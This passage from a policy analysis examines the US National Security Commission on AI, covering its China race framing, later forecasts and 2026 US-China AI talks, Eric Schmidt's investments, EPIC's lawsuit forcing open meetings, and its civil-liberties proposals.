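The loop is most damaging if the original fear was mistaken. Transformer's article argues that it was mistaken about AGI, drawing on a paper its author wrote with the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" towards general AI. Beijing has also not concentrated the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would have to. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

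Chan told Congress much the same about Beijing's goals, but Transformer also quotes him, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. By his figures, Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each.

China's public plans for industry are limited evidence of its aims because they reveal little about military research. Chan noted that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. Beijing's modest aims may also partly reflect a shortage of chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make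 little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, the export controls that critics of the race dislike may be partly responsible for China's restraint, which might not last if China had a large supply of chips.

Outside AGI, the contest is much easier to document. Reif reported that nine of the ten universities with the most papers in leading science journals were Chinese in 2025, compared with one in 2016. China led high-quality research in 66 of 74 important technologies that year, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Darby and Sewall had no case of Beijing using other countries' dependence against them, but Sullivan supplied one. During trade disputes, China cut off supplies of processed rare earths and magnets, which many advanced products need. This makes Darby and Sewall's general fear more credible, though it doesn't confirm their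 account of 5G, because it involved a supply chain rather than a telecoms network.

Sullivan nevertheless calls the idea of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive", because the contest has no end date and covers production and everyday use as well as invention. He wants the United States to gain lasting advantages over China but also to cooperate with it to avoid a race to the bottom.

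Darby's version of the argument is therefore better supported than the commission's. China has plainly competed in chips, biotechnology and network equipment, the areas he cared about most. The Chinese government's stated goals provide much less support for the commission's belief in first-mover advantages. The technology could still give first movers an advantage, whatever Beijing intends.

### The forecasts, and Schmidt's second thoughts

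Darby and Sewall expected China to pass the United States in research spending by 2025. Whether it did depends on how one converts the currencies. On OECD figures adjusted for price differences, China's total was within a few per cent of America's in 2023 and growing faster, so it probably drew level at about the time they predicted. At market exchange rates, China was still spending only about half as much. The United States also still spent more on basic research at universities and government laboratories, the kind of open-ended work that Darby and Sewall most wanted to revive. According to Foreign Affairs, the United States spent $78 billion on it in 2023 and China spent $57 billion after adjusting for prices, but China's figure had nearly quadrupled in ten years.

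The commission forecast that China could lead the world in AI by 2031. Chan judged in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by several months or more. China was doing better in adoption. Its models, which anyone can download and adapt, had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Darby defined leadership by whose technology the world installs. Americans who share that definition would have more reason to worry than those who look only at the most capable model.

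The trends behind the forecast have also changed. Washington restricted chip exports, and American companies began spending far more than the $40 billion the commission proposed for federal research. The commission could say that its warning helped prompt the chip controls, but it can claim less credit for the investment boom, which was mainly a response to commercial demand.

Eric Schmidt, the commission's chairman, who had told Congress to organise and win, has since moved some way towards the critics. In March 2025 he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it, the same loop the critics describe. That August, Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu argued in the *New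 York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI while China put existing AI to use.

This is only a partial change of mind, because *Superintelligence Strategy* still recommended keeping advanced chips from rivals and relied on deterrence, with each country holding back because the other could disable its project. Such a balance might prevent a reckless rush to build superintelligence. It would also require each side to spy on the other's laboratories and prepare to attack them, which is very different from what Garcia had in mind.

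### The talks of 2026

By late 2026 the US and China were holding official talks on AI, although President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that they held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both measures and said the next round would take place in November.

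Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Earlier in 2026 he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. In November he told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

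Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that competition had nothing to do with it. This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, into the area where the commission had thought Chinese promises worthless. However, the Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. Even in Bessent's version, it is unclear what "involved" means, and an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by a machine might count.

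These events contradict the strongest claim, that race framing makes cooperation impossible. Rivalry may even have helped, since a government most needs an emergency line to a country it fears. But the agreements are limited. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

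Trump's own explanation is the best evidence for a weaker form of the objection, which is that the framing hinders cooperation when an agreement might slow American companies down. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The framing still allowed talks, warnings and a general principle about human control, which required the United States to give up very little.

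Without cooperation, some attacks could be harder to detect. Chan warned that someone planning an attack could split the work between American and Chinese models so that no single company saw enough to become suspicious. An American lead would not prevent this. Companies in both countries would need some way to exchange information, and Chan suggested common safety protocols and a channel for sharing signs of suspicious use.

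## Industry ties, closed meetings and civil liberties

Privacy and civil liberties campaigners asked who had written the commission's recommendations and who would make money from them. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) argued that companies competing for defence contracts had executives on the commission and stood to profit from the spending it recommended. Winters also criticised the commission for working in private until a court stopped it, and for then urging Congress to spend far more on AI without proposing specific protections for the people affected.

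Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that had sued the commission, so he was not neutral. But most of his claims are factual and fairly easy to check. His claims about membership and secrecy are better supported than his claim about profit.

### Who had a seat

According to EPIC's list, four of the 15 commissioners in December 2019 worked for large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. In response to complaints of bias, Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, has said that most members came from outside the industry.

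That is true if "industry" means companies like those four. But Schmidt, Darby and Gilman Louie were technology investors, which brings the total to seven. Another commissioner, Katharina McFarland, was a consultant who had once run acquisition policy at the Pentagon, so whether industry had a majority depends on whether she counts as industry. The others came mainly from universities, research institutes and government. None worked for a privacy group, and EPIC had failed to persuade Congress to appoint people who supported its guidelines for AI.

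Senior members of six congressional committees picked 12 of the commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries picked the rest. They had a decent reason to involve executives, since much of the country's AI expertise was inside a few companies, but that is a better reason to call executives as witnesses than to give them votes.

### Schmidt's investments

Most of the criticism about conflicts of interest concerns Eric Schmidt. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he had invested in AI startups while chairing the commission, without telling the public. One was Beacon, whose freight management software uses AI. Schmidt had disclosed that investment to the government, and CNBC said there was no indication that he had broken any rule.

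Two months later the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) sent the defence secretary a letter that added findings from the news site Protocol. Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. The firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt was chairman. Warren saw a "clear conflict of interest", because the spending Schmidt recommended could go to companies in which he and his partners had invested more than $2 billion.

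She also asked whether Schmidt had received a waiver from the ethics rules, and whether anyone had advised him to sell his stake in Beacon or withdraw from related decisions. A conflict of interest isn't in itself an offence, and officials can manage one through steps like these. Her letter doesn't establish whether they did.

EPIC learned through its lawsuit that Schmidt's ethics form was 38 pages long, when such forms are usually about a dozen pages at most. According to Winters, the government withheld the contents. A confidential form may help an ethics official decide whether a chairman should step aside, but it doesn't help readers of the final report decide how far to trust his advice.

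Schmidt also had money invested on China's side of the supposed race. In 2019 his private foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that channels money to the Chinese investment firm Hillhouse Capital, according to the Tech Transparency Project's 2024 report *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. Hillhouse had backed Yitu, whose face recognition software Chinese police use. In its final report two years later, the commission called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and cited it as an example of what the West was competing against.

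The same investigation found that an employee of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, had asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity" in China. A research director agreed to help. Ethics rules bar someone in Schmidt's position from using government staff time for private purposes, so the allegation is more specific than any in Warren's letter. The emails don't show whom the staff suggested.

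Schmidt's Hillhouse investment makes a purely financial explanation of the race framing less convincing, because his commission wanted tighter controls on technology for China, which could have hurt the Chinese companies in that fund. The sums were also small for a billionaire. His career is a likelier source of bias. After decades of building and funding technology, he may sincerely believe that the country needs more of it, and that belief would not appear on a disclosure form.

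### Darby's interest

The case against Darby is based on the public fund that he and Sewall wanted to model on In-Q-Tel, their employer. None of the findings about Schmidt's investments concerns Darby.

They disclosed the connection in the essay, so nobody can fairly accuse them of hiding their interest. Readers can also see that the proposal came from people who might benefit from it, and can look for a second opinion. In-Q-Tel has no shareholders, and they proposed a fund like it, not necessarily more money for In-Q-Tel itself.

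But disclosing an employer doesn't make the advice any better. People who run an investment fund tend to notice problems that a fund could solve. They may also underrate alternatives, such as larger research grants or buying more from small companies. A not-for-profit can still gain staff, money and influence if the government adopts its methods. Naming an employer also doesn't reveal what its executives earn or whether they have their own money in the companies it backs.

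Support from the commission wouldn't be independent, because Darby and Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, were both members. An outside comparison of In-Q-Tel's record with other ways of spending the same money would help. It would need to estimate how many of the startups would have found private investors anyway, and how many produced something the agencies went on to use. If In-Q-Tel did well in that comparison, Darby's job would hardly matter.

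### EPIC v. AI Commission

The commission first met in March 2019, with no public notice. By that autumn it had held at least 13 meetings and heard more than 100 briefings in private. EPIC asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings, got neither, and sued on 27 September. According to Lawfare, EPIC argued that openness was especially important for the commission because the public has so little oversight of national security.

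The suit relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to hand over existing records on request. It also relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups of outside advisers to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. In October Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC's request for an emergency order, finding that EPIC had not shown irreparable harm.

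The government then argued that the information law didn't apply because the commission wasn't an agency. McFadden, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected this on 3 December 2019 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Congress had described the commission as an establishment in the executive branch, and the law covers any such establishment. McFadden compared the government's invitation to ignore the plain text to "a stranger offering candy to a child". Congress had also created a cybersecurity commission in the same defence act and explicitly exempted it from the law.

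In January 2020, the commission began releasing records and asked the court to dismiss the open-meetings claims. After losing its argument that the commission wasn't an agency, the government argued in NSCAI's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss FACA Claims* (2020) that an agency couldn't also be an advisory committee. Alternatively, it argued that the open-meetings law exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and the commissioners were technically federal employees.

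McFadden ruled against both arguments on 1 June. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) held that the two laws could apply together because one covers existing records and the other covers future meetings. The commissioners were neither permanent nor part-time, since they had day jobs and met every month or two for a body that would soon close. If the government were right, any agency could avoid the law by temporarily putting private citizens on its payroll. He ordered the commission to open its meetings and records.

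The NSCAI held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, 16 months after it began work. EPIC and the government settled the last issue in their lawsuit, legal fees, in July 2021.

NSCAI gave a more favorable account of its openness in its final report. It described itself as "committed to transparency" and counted five public sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released under information requests and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. Those numbers are respectable, but the commission didn't mention in that account that it had fought in court to keep its meetings closed. It deserves more credit for asking the public for comments in May 2020, shortly before it lost in court.

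The records EPIC obtained give some idea of what the commissioners heard. One outside presentation described American AI policy as direct competition with China and warned that the United States was slow to adopt AI. Another recommended AI tools for screening job applicants. EPIC counted only one mention of AI's privacy risks in the first batch of working group papers. An unattributed report on Chinese surveillance called its consequences "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as a "killer application" for AI. These records don't prove what the commissioners believed, since a commission on China and AI would naturally collect such material.

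The commission wrote its interim report of November 2019 entirely while its meetings were closed. In *Report Raises New Concerns About Privacy Safeguards for US AI Deployment* (2019), EPIC objected that the commission had criticised Europe's main privacy law as an obstacle to common standards. The commission's final report had a chapter on civil liberties. This can't simply be credited to the court, because the commission had already called for respect for privacy and due process in the interim report and published privacy recommendations for Covid contact tracing in May 2020. The complaint about secrecy is therefore strong against the interim report but rather weak against the final one, which outsiders could read and criticise in draft.

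### Safeguards without limits

That chapter is number 8. In the summary, NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*, the commissioners accept that AI lets officials combine scattered data into a revealing picture of someone's life, and that face recognition may be "outpacing rules for their proper use". The main safeguards they proposed, as EPIC listed them, were:

- compulsory assessments of an AI system's risks and its effects on people;
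- updated standards for privacy notices and privacy assessments;
- an independent auditor for AI systems;
- power for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, to oversee AI;
- a task force to recommend legal restrictions on the government's use of AI.

The commission also wanted people to have better ways to challenge decisions that involved AI. But it said it "will not endeavor to draw all of the lines" between acceptable and unacceptable uses. EPIC had asked it to draw those lines, arguing that without "express, binding limits" the technology would develop faster than the government could regulate it.

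If a border agency uses face recognition on a million travellers and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand, the agency will stop about 1,000 innocent people. An assessment would make the agency estimate that number in advance, an auditor could check the estimate, and a complaints process would help some of the travellers afterwards. The agency could do all this properly and still keep using the system in the same way. A binding limit, by contrast, might forbid it to detain anyone based on a match alone, or to use the system at all until errors fell below a set level.

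In *The Government is Racing to Deploy AI*, Patrick Toomey (2021) of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reached a similar conclusion to EPIC's, though he was more generous and praised the proposals for civil rights assessments, independent testing and redress. But the commission wanted "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle" by 2025, and he thought strong protections should arrive at the same time as the systems. Because the public didn't know which systems were in use, the ACLU filed its own request for records with the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies, according to Axios' *ACLU to FOIA information about national security uses of AI*.

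Some commissioners defended the task force in The Hill's *Caution ahead*, written with Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, two members of the privacy board. They didn't oppose legal limits, but argued that the government first had to understand the gaps in existing law, such as whether agencies could buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant and feed them into AI. The board couldn't do this alone because its remit covered only counterterrorism. A temporary task force could review the whole government and propose reforms.

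This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the commission ignored the problem, and rules written in a hurry can be bad. But it doesn't answer Toomey's criticism, because agencies had a deadline for adopting AI, while the restrictions had to wait until someone set up a task force, the task force reported and Congress acted. The commission drafted legislation for other recommendations, so it could have drafted at least a few narrow prohibitions for the clearest cases.

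Schmidt's views gave critics further reason for suspicion. In December 2021, after the commission had closed, he suggested waiting "until something bad happens" before deciding how to regulate AI, and said that China wasn't letting regulation stop it. He was using the race framing to argue directly against binding limits. The report he had signed nine months earlier was much stricter and recommended assessments before deployment.

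Events since then mostly support the critics. The closest thing to binding limits came in October 2024, when the Biden White House barred national security agencies from using AI for certain purposes, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. But this was presidential policy, which a later president can change without Congress. In April 2025 the Trump administration issued guidance on how agencies should buy AI. The Reuters reporters Taylor and Ulmer noted that it exempted national security and defence systems, which the commission had been set up to consider.

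The commission had wanted to give the privacy board more power over AI, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, including Felten and LeBlanc, and left it without a quorum. A safeguard that depends on an oversight body can fail when that body is weakened, which is a reason to write at least some limits into law.

### What became law, and who gained

The commission plainly had influence, but it's hard to say how much. Its final report said that Congress had already put "a number of" its recommendations into the defence act for 2021. That September the commission said on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law. Neither statement gives the number of recommendations that Congress enacted.

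It is also unclear how much money the commission influenced. Warren's letter cited $75 million that the Senate's version of a later defence bill set aside for carrying out the commission's recommendations. It also quoted Schmidt as saying that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion". Schmidt had an obvious reason to claim credit, and his critics had a reason to believe him because greater influence would make their concerns about the commission more serious.

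Chip funding is the best example of a commission recommendation that led to government spending. Congress approved about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research in 2022, more than the $35 billion the commission had suggested for manufacturing. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* found that Schmidt and his associates had played a major part in shaping the law, and that it could benefit companies in his network of investments. But Congress might well have passed something similar without him, because the pandemic had caused a chip shortage that stopped car factories, and chipmakers lobbied hard for the subsidies.

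The companies with seats on the commission have since won a good deal of military work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The suppliers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which had seats, and OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and the startup Reflection, which did not (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The four with seats are among the country's biggest cloud computing companies, so the Pentagon would probably have called on them anyway.

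This is why the last step in Winters's chain is the weakest. There is no good evidence that a commissioner steered a particular contract to a particular company. The critics can say that the commission recommended more public spending on AI in general, which benefits a large supplier whether or not it has any special favour. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues more broadly in its *Big Tech enters the war business* that companies use talk of the national interest as cover for gaining money and power, and that it lets them present demands for accountability as a threat to the country. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone having been corrupt, and it fits Schmidt's remarks about regulation well.

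After the commission, Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari formed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private think tank funded by the same Schmidt family foundation that invested in the Hillhouse fund. The project hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff and published a blog post that attributed protective AI regulation partly to "virtue signaling". Goldman (2025) reported that by June 2025 the project was filling a Washington convention centre with executives, army officers and politicians for an exhibition that included panels on winning the "AI innovation race".

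The commission's successor is a private project, so it doesn't have to open its meetings or release its records. Its funding is public knowledge, but the rulings that EPIC won against the commission can't be used to find out whom the project consults.
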